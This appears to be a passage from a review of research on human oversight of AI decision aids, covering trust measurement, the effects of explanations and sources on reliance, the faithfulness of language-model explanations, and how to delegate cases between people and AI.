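Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. One of the best-known questionnaires, by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury (2000), has 12 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Some express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and others express trust, such as "The system is reliable". A later questionnaire by Moritz Körber (2018) covers the system's competence and predictability, its developers' intentions, the person's familiarity with such systems and their general disposition to trust. An overseer has to decide whether to accept a particular recommendation, and both questionnaires cover much more than that.

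People who report more trust in a system do not consistently rely on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". A qualitative synthesis, *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reports that drops in stated trust do not consistently change reliance and that few studies measure calibration. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, because trust is a broad impression and reliance varies from case to case.

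Lee and Moray's finding explains part of the gap. Two radiologists with the same trust score may differ in self-confidence, so that one follows the tool and the other does not. People may also use the scale differently, so that one person's 5 expresses as much trust as another's 6. Both differences weaken the correlation between trust and reliance across people. But even if people with high scores rely on the tool no more than people with low scores, a particular person's reliance could still fall whenever their trust falls.

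A higher trust score does not by itself show better oversight. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, a meta-analysis of 90 studies, Atf and Lewis (2025) found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. That result alone does not show that people rely more on systems that are more explainable, or that they rely on them at the right times.

### What counts as appropriate trust?

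If more trust is not always better, researchers need a standard for the right amount. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 papers from 2012 to mid-2022 and found no agreed standard. Some papers define appropriate trust as a match between how well people think a system performs and how well it does perform. Others define it as the share of tasks on which people follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In one paper on human-robot teams, appropriate trust requires people to give the robot only the tasks it does better or more safely.

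The same person's trust can be appropriate by one of these definitions and not by another. Anna's average expectation matches the tool's accuracy, so her trust is appropriate by the first definition. By the second, she is right to follow the tool in 88% of cases and wrong in 12%. By a standard like the third, her trust is inappropriate in every unusual case, because she delegates work that she does better herself.

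Mehrotra and colleagues sort the terms by whether each one concerns a person's beliefs, intentions or actions. They reserve "appropriate trust" for beliefs. It requires the person's belief about the system's trustworthiness to equal its actual trustworthiness. "Well-placed trust" concerns the person's intentions, and "justified trust" concerns their actions.

Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of Mary, a driver who doubts the accuracy of her GPS but plans to use it because it is better than nothing. The GPS is good, so her belief is wrong but her intention to use it is right. Halfway there she recognises a landmark and turns the GPS off, because she still thinks it is poor. On their account, her action is now wrong as well. But turning it off may be sensible if she knows the rest of the way. Whether the action is right depends on Mary's own knowledge as well as the quality of the system,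 as the experiments on self-confidence also suggest.

They also call trust "warranted" if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A radiologist who correctly believes that a tool is good, but only because its screen looks professional, has trust that is appropriate but not warranted. The radiologist would trust a bad tool with the same screen just as much.

The division makes it easier to see what a given paper studied, although under it "trust" includes what Lee and See would call intention and reliance. It also helps explain why results are hard to compare. Mehrotra and colleagues found that nearly 40% of the papers measured people's stated trust, about 26% measured behaviour, and nearly 20% combined the two.

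Stated trust is hard to compare with a system's performance because the two are measured in different units. Nobody can say whether a trust score of 5 out of 7 is too high for a tool that is right 88% of the time. Many researchers therefore vary the system's reliability and check whether trust changes with it. One experiment lowered reliability from 100% to 67%, then to 50%, then to 0%. Such designs can show whether people notice large changes, which is a form of resolution, but they cannot establish calibration. As Mehrotra and colleagues point out, someone may trust a perfect system slightly more than a nearly perfect one and still trust both far too little.

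### Asking about trust after every decision

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured participants' trust in a simulated AI after each of 30 problems. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task.

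Laypeople answered two-option school science questions, and doctors recruited online chose among four diagnoses for artificial patients. On their own, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. An AI that stated its confidence accurately was right about 71% of the time. In another version of the science task, the AI overstated its confidence and was right 64% of the time.

In their first study, with 80 people, Srinivasan and Thomason looked at problems on which the participant and the AI initially disagreed, grouped by the trust rating the participant had given just before. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at other times. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. Across the three versions of the task, trust correlated positively with switching to the AI's answer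 (0.80 to 0.95) and with over-reliance (0.50 to 0.78), and negatively with under-reliance (−0.90 to −0.74).

These correlations measure something different from the Patton and Wickens results they seem to contradict. Srinivasan and Thomason correlated the trust ratings with the average behaviour at each rating, which removes most of the variation between decisions. Suppose the chance of switching rose steadily from 30% at a rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, with equal numbers of decisions at each rating. The correlation would be 1 for the averages but only about 0.25 for the individual decisions. The averages also combine different people, so they don't show how much a change in one person's trust changes that person's behaviour.

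Srinivasan and Thomason call very high or low trust a bias that impairs people's judgement. The figures fit a simpler account, in which people who trust the AI more accept more of its advice, both right and wrong, but are no worse at telling which is which.

### Adapting the explanation to the person's trust

In the next experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether an AI could counteract these tendencies. The AI added a short argument for its answer when a participant's rating was below 5, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when the rating was above 8. They tested each kind of explanation separately and then both together.

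When trust was low, the supporting arguments reduced under-reliance by 13–31% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 10–19%. When trust was high, the counterarguments reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%. These figures cover only problems where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Giving everyone explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting arguments made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

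Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, because participants who received a supporting argument had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. In a separate experiment, making people with high trust wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance, even though they were shown no explanation. A 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust, but it appeared before the answer, so it gave them no extra time to consider the answer.

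A final experiment replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards. Thirty people used it with adaptive explanations and 30 without.

| At moments of low or high trust | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
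| Under-reliance plus over-reliance, low and high trust combined | 83.5% | 68.2% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the gap between the shares of good and bad advice that people accepted, the same measure of selectivity used for reviewers A, B and C above. The gap rose from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points, so adaptation seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad.

However, the participants' own ratings determined which moments counted as low or high trust, and the explanations could have influenced later ratings, so the moments compared may have differed in ways other than trust. The trends were similar when Srinivasan and Thomason calculated results for each person before averaging them, but most comparisons at low or high trust included fewer than ten people.

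The method would also be difficult to use in a hospital. The participants learned the correct answer within seconds, while a radiologist may wait days for confirmation or never receive it. The method requires a measure of how much the person trusts the AI. Asking people to rate their trust did not noticeably change their behaviour, but asking after every scan would be tiresome. Srinivasan and Thomason instead tried to estimate trust from earlier decisions. Their best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with people's ratings, and no estimation method reliably identified moments of low or high trust.

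### Trust in the system and trust on the next case

Trust is an expectation about what a system will do, so it resembles the projection level of situation awareness more than perception or comprehension. This comparison is an interpretation, since Lee and See mention situation awareness as a separate influence on behaviour and do not treat trust as one of its levels.

The main difference is that an overseer's projection is an expectation about the next case, while most trust questionnaires cover the system as a whole. Anna and Clara could both truthfully say they expect the tool to be right 88% of the time, and a question about overall trust would not reveal that only Clara expects it to do badly on unusual scans.

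Asking people to rate their trust more often does not solve this problem. Participants in Srinivasan and Thomason's study rated their trust up to 30 times, but they based each rating on all their experience so far and gave it before seeing the next question. The ratings could therefore reflect a recent failure, but not whether the next question was of a kind the AI tended to get wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason cite two earlier studies that came closer to measuring projection by asking people how confident they were in the AI's accuracy on an individual question.

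One definition that Mehrotra and colleagues collected also comes closer. Under it, trust is justified if the person can reliably predict the system's output. But an overseer also needs to judge whether that output will be right. A radiologist may correctly predict that the tool will flag a bright patch, but must also recognise the patch as calcium to know that the flag will be wrong.

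## Explainability

A radiologist can learn from an explanation that a head-scan tool reacts to any bright patch, but must still look at the scan to see that a particular patch is calcium. Explainability researchers have hoped that explanations would help people understand the system and examine the case. But in their experiments, people who learned more about a system did not always examine the case more carefully.

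### Explanation, interpretability and transparency

An explanation gives the reasons for an output, while interpretability is a property of the system, roughly how well people can understand it. Researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues argue that nobody can set or measure it directly. A designer can reduce the number of inputs a model uses, or show people its inner workings, and a researcher can then measure whether people predict its output better or catch more of its mistakes. On this view, whether a model is interpretable depends on what people can do with it rather than how simple it looks to its designer.

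Some models are simple enough to read directly. A linear regression, for example, multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A deep neural network is too complex for that, so engineers use a separate method to explain its output afterwards. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) mention methods that approximate the network with a simpler model, and heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that mattered most. They acknowledge that such explanations can be unreliable.

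Transparency usually means showing people how a system works or what it is doing. In 2023 Mica Endsley distinguished it from explainability by timing. Transparent displays, such as the agent displays that show a vehicle's state, reasoning and forecast, help people understand the system while it operates, whereas explanations come afterwards. A radiologist may have a few seconds to read a display during a shift, but could spend half an hour learning why the tool failed last week. Computer scientists seldom follow this usage. Most of the experiments below showed the explanation next to the recommendation, so in Endsley's terms they tested transparency.

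### Four ways to explain one flag

Suppose the head-scan tool flags a bleed. Its designers could explain the flag in several ways:

| Kind of explanation | What the radiologist might see | What the radiologist can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | A heatmap over one bright patch | Whether the patch is blood or calcium |
| Example-based | Three earlier scans that the tool treats as similar, with their confirmed diagnoses | Whether this scan really resembles them |
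| Natural-language | "The dense area on the left suggests fresh blood." | Whether the area is there, and whether it has another cause |
| Counterfactual | "A patch half as bright would not have raised a flag." | Whether brightness is a good reason to suspect a bleed here |

The heatmap mostly helps the radiologist examine the patient's scan, while the counterfactual shows more about the tool. A counterfactual is a contrastive explanation, an explanation of why one outcome occurred instead of another. Tim Miller's review of how people explain things made contrastive explanations popular with designers.

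Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked laypeople to rate six styles of written explanation for decisions such as a refused loan. Participants did not generally find the contrastive styles easiest to understand or like them best, and preferences varied with the person and the situation. Participants imagined that the decisions were about them, whereas an overseer has to judge whether a decision is right and may need a different kind of explanation.

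### From explanation to override

The usual argument for explanations is that they help overseers understand a recommendation, notice when it is wrong, and then override it. Senoner and colleagues expected that experts would compare the AI's explanation with their own knowledge, and would therefore follow more of its correct predictions and overrule more of its wrong ones.

Oversight can fail at any step. A radiologist might misread the heatmap, or fully understand the tool and still miss the calcium. Another might see the calcium but read the tool's confidently worded explanation and decide that the tool must be right.

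### Predicting what a model will say

One way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them what it will predict. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression.

In the first experiment, all participants who had a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had a model with eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights, and the other half saw only its prediction. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

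People who saw the two weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, predicted the model's output better than anyone else. People who saw all eight weights made the worst predictions, so they would have understood the model better without seeing the weights.

People who understood the model better did not make better use of its predictions. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-input model's predictions, though following their model more closely would have made both groups more accurate. In another of the experiments, there was no meaningful difference in the weight of advice either.

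When people understand a model, their reliance on it can also be harder to measure. In a pilot study, people who had seen the model's two weights gave first estimates for the next apartment that were close to the model's prediction, before they had seen that prediction. They seem to have learned the model's rule and applied it themselves, and RAIR and RSR miss this kind of influence.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

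Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether understanding a model helps people notice its errors, using an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom to its predicted price, or $1.05 million in total, which was far too much for such a small home. Anyone who understood the weights could have spotted the problem, yet people who saw them corrected the prediction less than people who did not. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels.

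The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. When participants priced every apartment before they encountered the model, the difference between the groups disappeared. In the last experiment, some participants saw a red message warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no message, but the researchers found no significant difference when there was one.

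Anchoring could also have contributed. People who understood the model had just written down its inflated price as their guess of its prediction, and may have stayed close to that number. But showing people the weights still did harm in the last experiment, which left out the guessing step, so this kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

The warning message is only a partial remedy, because it requires knowing which cases are unusual. The researchers suggest training a second model to detect them.

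The researchers found the model's weakness by reading its weights and designed the apartment to exploit it, so understanding a model can expose its errors to someone who is looking for them. Participants were busy pricing the apartment, and many seem not to have noticed that it was strange. In terms of situation awareness, they comprehended the model better but perceived less of the case, though this is an interpretation because the experiments did not measure awareness. It suggests that overseers might learn more about a tool's weaknesses in training than from details added to every case.

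### Reasons that persuade

Many experiments had found that people make better decisions when an AI explains itself. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) pointed out that in these experiments the AI was usually much better at the task than the people, for example at spotting fake hotel reviews. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them tell when the AI is wrong.

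Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Some participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered 20 law school admission questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. All the AI-assisted groups saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the law questions.

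On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. No explanation raised scores significantly above those with just the recommendation and confidence in any of the three tasks. When the AI explained only its recommended answer, people did better on the cases the AI got right. On the beer reviews and law questions, they also did worse on the cases it got wrong.

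The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Most people working alone judged those reviews correctly, and participants learned the right answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues therefore suggest that a few obvious mistakes made participants wary of the AI. If so, participants may have learned more from the mistakes than from the explanations.

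A more recent experiment found that explanations did improve decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the cars. Plain-language explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but the evidence for any effect is borderline, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.33.

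People who saw explanations followed 74.6% of the correct advice, compared with 69.9% without them, and 62.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 60.0%. Because three quarters of the advice was correct, the net gain in accuracy was about

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 = 2.9 percentage points.

As the researchers warn, this gain is no evidence that people judged the advice better. They may just have followed the AI more often.

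Half of the participants also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical specifications alone. When these two verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 71% to 80%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 37.5% to 25%. The AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed. Both verdicts came from the same language model, so each was only weak confirmation of the other, but participants seem to have treated their agreement as if it came from two separate opinions.

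### The cost of checking

People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this over-reliance as partly a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

Suppose a factory inspector's AI is wrong about 5% of products, and each uncaught error adds ten minutes of work later. A check that always finds the error saves an average of 0.05 × 600 = 30 seconds of later work. If checking a product takes a minute, the inspector saves time by accepting the AI's recommendation unchecked, but if an explanation cuts the check to five seconds, checking is worthwhile.

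The results fit this account. On harder tasks, explanations reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's prediction. Over-reliance increased when explanations were harder to understand and decreased when the bonus for correct answers was larger. Participants were also willing to give up some of their pay for an AI with more understandable explanations.

This may help explain why highlighting did so little for Bansal and colleagues' participants. They took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so a highlight could not have saved them much work. The law questions took about a minute, but participants who read a short argument for one answer still needed to consider the other three.

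In 2024 Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that explanations help people make better decisions when people can use them to verify the AI's answer. Many explanations don't allow this. A buyer who knows that a model adds $350,000 per bathroom can see how it reached a price, but still can't tell what the apartment is worth. A worker who sees a heatmap over a missing component can check the answer by looking at that spot.

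Senoner and colleagues tested heatmaps of this kind with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each worker inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, next to a picture of a faultless board. All the workers saw an AI's quality score for each board, and a randomly assigned half also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of good and defective boards that a worker identified correctly, was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap. Workers with heatmaps were no slower, and nearly three quarters of them did better than the AI.

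In one study, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. The groups with and without heatmaps both found 90.4% of the lesions, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

The table compares these results with those for used cars. Each cell gives the figure without explanations, then with them. The gap between the two shares again measures how selective people were.

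| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 93.5% → 98.6% | 13.6% → 3.1% | 79.9 → 95.5 |
| Radiologists | 72.4% → 82.1% | 42.3% → 49.2% | 30.1 → 32.9 |
| People judging used cars | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 9.9 → 12.3 |

Only the factory workers became much more selective. The radiologists followed more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, much like participants in the experiments with laypeople. The workers may have been more selective because they could check the AI's highlights more easily. A worker can compare a highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless board, but a radiologist still has to decide whether a highlighted shadow is a lesion.

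The figures for wrong advice are less reliable than they look. Based on its published accuracy, the AI was wrong on only about five images in each experiment. The factory result therefore shows that heatmaps helped workers with a handful of particular boards, and other boards might have given a different result. The figures for correct advice rest on about 195 boards and 45 X-rays.

### Explanations and sources from a language model

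Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these explanations affect reliance. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half the questions correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

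| Answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone had the effect an overseer needs, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones.

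The best display depends on how often the AI is right. Sources alone gave the highest accuracy here, but if people behaved the same way with a better assistant, sources plus an explanation would give higher accuracy once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. Most people would use a chatbot more reliable than that, so a designer who maximises accuracy could end up choosing the display that makes errors harder to catch.

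The effort of using sources limited even their benefit. Participants opened a link in only 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. Those who opened a link spent about twice as long on the question. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who ignored the links. Careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links might not explain the whole difference. The sources in the study were also real and relevant, and Kim and colleagues warn that chatbots sometimes provide links that are neither.

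Explanations sometimes contain evidence against the answer they support. Theta wrongly answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts roughly half the continent's people in Brazil. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The drop is useful, but it rests on three questions that may have differed in other ways.

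Conversation may add to the problem. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some experience of AI to audit 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones, 14 of which the detection system had judged correctly. One group saw only the system's verdicts, another had a dashboard of charts explaining them, and a third could question a chatbot that used the same explanation methods.

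| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI when only it was right (RAIR) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong (RSR) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Participants rated the chatbot as slightly more useful than the dashboard, but chatbot users gave up nearly nine in ten of their correct answers when the system was wrong. Their accuracy still rose to about 70%, the level they could have reached by accepting every verdict. The published test statistics for relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) look too large for 57 people. A rough recalculation from the averages and spreads suggests that the fall in RSR is still significant but the rise in RAIR may not be.

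### Do the stated reasons describe the process?

A language model's explanation can be a good argument for its answer without describing how the model reached it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes that process. Kim and colleagues cite several studies that found language models' explanations were often unfaithful, and others that found it easy to make a model rationalise false information. Users have no reliable way to check whether an explanation is faithful, and even developers find it extremely hard without access to the model's internals.

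To prepare their experiment, Kim and colleagues told ChatGPT that a particular answer was correct and asked why, once for the right answer to each question and once for the wrong one. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph supporting either answer, similar to what it wrote when they asked only the question. These paragraphs can't describe how the model chose its answer, because the researchers had chosen it. Participants who saw no sources rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7.

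Many people nonetheless take such text as an account of the model's reasoning. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine of them thought its responses showed somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers. Step-by-step solutions to maths problems were especially convincing. Three participants who knew a lot about language models disagreed.

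Faithfulness is easier to test when an explanation ranks the inputs of a simpler model. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the inputs that an explanation ranked highest with other realistic values, and measured how far the model's probability for its original verdict fell:

faithfulness score = average of (original probability − average probability after replacing the top k inputs), for k = 1 to 5

If those inputs really drove the verdict, the probability should fall sharply. If it barely moves, the explanation has probably named the wrong inputs.

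How much faithfulness matters depends on the overseer's goal. A reader checking an answer about Brazil's population needs correct figures, whether or not the model used them. But an overseer trying to anticipate the model's next mistake needs to know what drives its answers. Suppose the head-scan tool flags a patch because it is bright, while its explanation gives the patch's irregular edge as the reason. The radiologist can still check the edge on this scan, but will be unprepared when the tool flags a smooth, bright calcium deposit on the next one.

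People can be too ready to accept an AI's errors even when its explanations are faithful. The drone chatbot drew its evidence from explanation methods applied to the detection system itself, yet the people who used it were the least likely to stick with their correct answers.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Most of these explanations support a conclusion the AI has already reached. In 2023 Miller proposed that the AI instead show the evidence for and against several hypotheses and leave the person to choose between them. For the head scan, the tool might list the patch's brightness and the patient's use of blood thinners as evidence for a bleed, and the patch's sharp edge and its presence on a scan from two years ago as evidence for calcium.

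This would remove the recommendation that people are tempted to accept and direct their attention to the patient instead of the tool. It also fits the argument about verification, because the radiologist can look up the old scan. But weighing several hypotheses takes longer than accepting one, and busy people may pick whichever has the longest list. If the tool is more accurate than its user, withholding its recommendation could also cause more errors than it prevents.

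A version of the review task by Bansal and colleagues, in which the AI highlighted evidence for both possible answers, comes closest to a test among these experiments. In one example, the AI was 62.7% confident when it wrongly recommended "positive" for a book review. It highlighted the most positive sentence, which might have persuaded a hurried reader to stop there, but it also highlighted the most negative one.

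In a pilot study, people followed fewer of the AI's errors when they saw arguments on both sides than when they saw only the case for its recommendation, but seeing both sides helped them less when the AI was right. In the main experiment, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions. The researchers also tried showing both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve, since they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

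This was only a partial test of Miller's idea, because the AI still made a recommendation and each review had only two possible answers. A full test would withhold the recommendation and use a task with several plausible answers, such as diagnosis. It should also include a group that sees the AI's recommendation and confidence, since that display did as well as any explanation in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

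## Delegation

An overseer can reject an AI's recommendation, with or without an explanation, but a person who delegates gives up that chance. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) defines a delegate as an AI agent that somebody employs to take an action "without reviewing its choice". Before the head-scan tool has produced anything, a radiologist who delegates has to decide who should read the scan.

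The delegator therefore needs to estimate how likely the system is to be right on this case and how likely they are to be right themselves. Someone taking advice needs these estimates less, because a disagreement between the system's answer and their own warns them to look again, a warning the delegator doesn't get.

### When to hand over a case

If only accuracy matters, a person should delegate a case when the AI is more likely than they are to get it right. For example, someone who gets 90% of the easy half of the cases right and 50% of the hard half should delegate only the hard half to an AI that gets 75% of each half right.

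| Who decides | Easy half | Hard half | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides everything | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| AI decides everything | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Person delegates a random half | 82.5% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Person delegates exactly the hard half | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Person delegates exactly the easy half | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |

The person delegates the same number of cases in each of the last three rows, but the results range over 20 points. Somebody who delegates half the cases and sorts a share q of them correctly scores 62.5 + 20q percent, so q has to be above 0.625 to beat the AI working alone. Sorting cases that well takes metaknowledge, a person's knowledge of which cases they will get right.

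Metaknowledge is enough here only because the AI is equally good on both halves. If the AI were right on 95% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones, it would still average 75%, but it would be better than the person on both halves, and the person should delegate everything. Someone who knew their own weaknesses perfectly and delegated only the hard half would score 72.5% instead of 75%.

### When people delegate and when the AI does

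Information systems researchers have also considered delegation from AI systems to people. In 2021 Aaron Baird and Likoebe Maruping proposed a theoretical framework in which either the person or the system can delegate work to the other. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues compared the two directions experimentally in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022). A manuscript version first submitted in 2019, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, gives the details.

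In the first experiment, 449 online workers classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels for each. One group worked alone. Another could hand any image to an AI. The researchers told this group how accurate the AI was overall and paid them for its correct answers, but didn't show them those answers.

A third group classified every image, and the researchers worked out afterwards what would have happened if the AI had delegated. The AI kept an image if its confidence score was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise, the person's answer counted.

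| Arrangement | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| Person can delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI delegates to the person | 87.0% |
| Best possible division of the images | 89.9% |

People gained about two points from being able to delegate, which could easily be due to chance. When the AI delegated, only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. People delegated fairly sensibly on the 59 easier images, handing over the harder ones more often. On the 41 images that fewer than 70% of people had classified correctly, how often they delegated was unrelated to difficulty.

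A second experiment, with 453 people, tested whether participants lacked a good rule for delegating. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. Participants given no rule delegated 13% of the images and scored 74.8%. A group advised to delegate every image they had rated below 4 delegated 34% and scored 76.7%. A last group, for whom the software delegated those images automatically, scored 77.5%. Neither the advised group nor the automatic group scored significantly better than the AI alone.

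Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were willing to use the AI but lacked metaknowledge. On the hard images, people's average certainty was unrelated to how many of them were right.

The participants still knew something about their own abilities. On the images they kept, they were right 43% of the time when they rated their certainty 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. The finding about hard images uses averages for each image, which can hide what individuals know. If one person knows dog breeds and another knows birds, both can rate themselves accurately on every picture while the averages show little of this knowledge.

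Some of the shortfall also came from the AI. People working alone got 28.3% of the images wrong, and the best possible division of images between them and the AI would have cut that by 18.2 percentage points. So the AI was right on about 64% of the images that people got wrong, well below its overall 77%. Participants knew only the overall figure, which overstated the AI's accuracy on the images they most needed to delegate.

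The results also do not rule out reluctance to delegate. When the software delegated every image for which people rated their certainty below 4, people reported higher certainty regardless of the image's difficulty. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some may have done so to keep the images for themselves.

In a later experiment with 289 people, some participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every image. This group delegated 12.4% of the images, compared with 12.0% in the group without feedback. But participants in both groups classified only a little over half the images correctly, far fewer than in the earlier experiments, and half of each group delegated at most one image in 100. Fügener and colleagues link the low scores to a general drop in performance among online workers during the pandemic. If many participants were paying little attention, the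 experiment can't show whether feedback would help attentive people.

The AI delegated well because its confidence scores were informative. They averaged 0.769, almost exactly its real accuracy. When the researchers blurred the images, the AI's accuracy fell to 54%, but delegating the images with scores below 0.5 still raised accuracy by about nine points.

Under this arrangement, the person overseeing the AI sees only the cases on which it is unsure, a drawback that an accuracy score does not show. If the head-scan tool gave a calcium deposit a 95% probability of being a bleed, it would not pass the scan to the radiologist, who would never see the mistake.

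### Why the most accurate system may not be the best delegate

If people delegate only some of their cases to a system, its accuracy on the cases they keep doesn't matter. Greenwood and colleagues modeled this mathematically.

Their example of a delegate is a shopping agent. The user knows how much she wants an item but not the state of the market, while the agent has information about the market but not about all her preferences. Each therefore faces some cases that they cannot tell apart, and the user has to make the same choice about delegating in all the cases that look the same to her.

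Greenwood and colleagues work through a case in which the user can distinguish four categories and the machine can distinguish four. The case can be read as a shopping problem, where each number in the middle of the table is the most the user should pay, in dollars. The loss is the squared difference between the chosen limit and the right one, and all 16 combinations of categories are equally likely.

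| Purchase | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | User's loss | Most accurate agent's loss | Best delegate's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| Average | | | | | 204 | 202 | 268 |

The most accurate agent uses the average of each column, so its limits are $14, $12, $40 and $10. But the user always knows that a type C purchase is worth $40 and has no reason to delegate it. A designer who leaves type C out of the averages gets limits of about $5.33, $2.67, $40 and $0. This agent does much worse on type C purchases, which it never receives, and much better on the other three types. Its average loss when working with the user is 5.3, compared with 54.5 for the most accurate agent.

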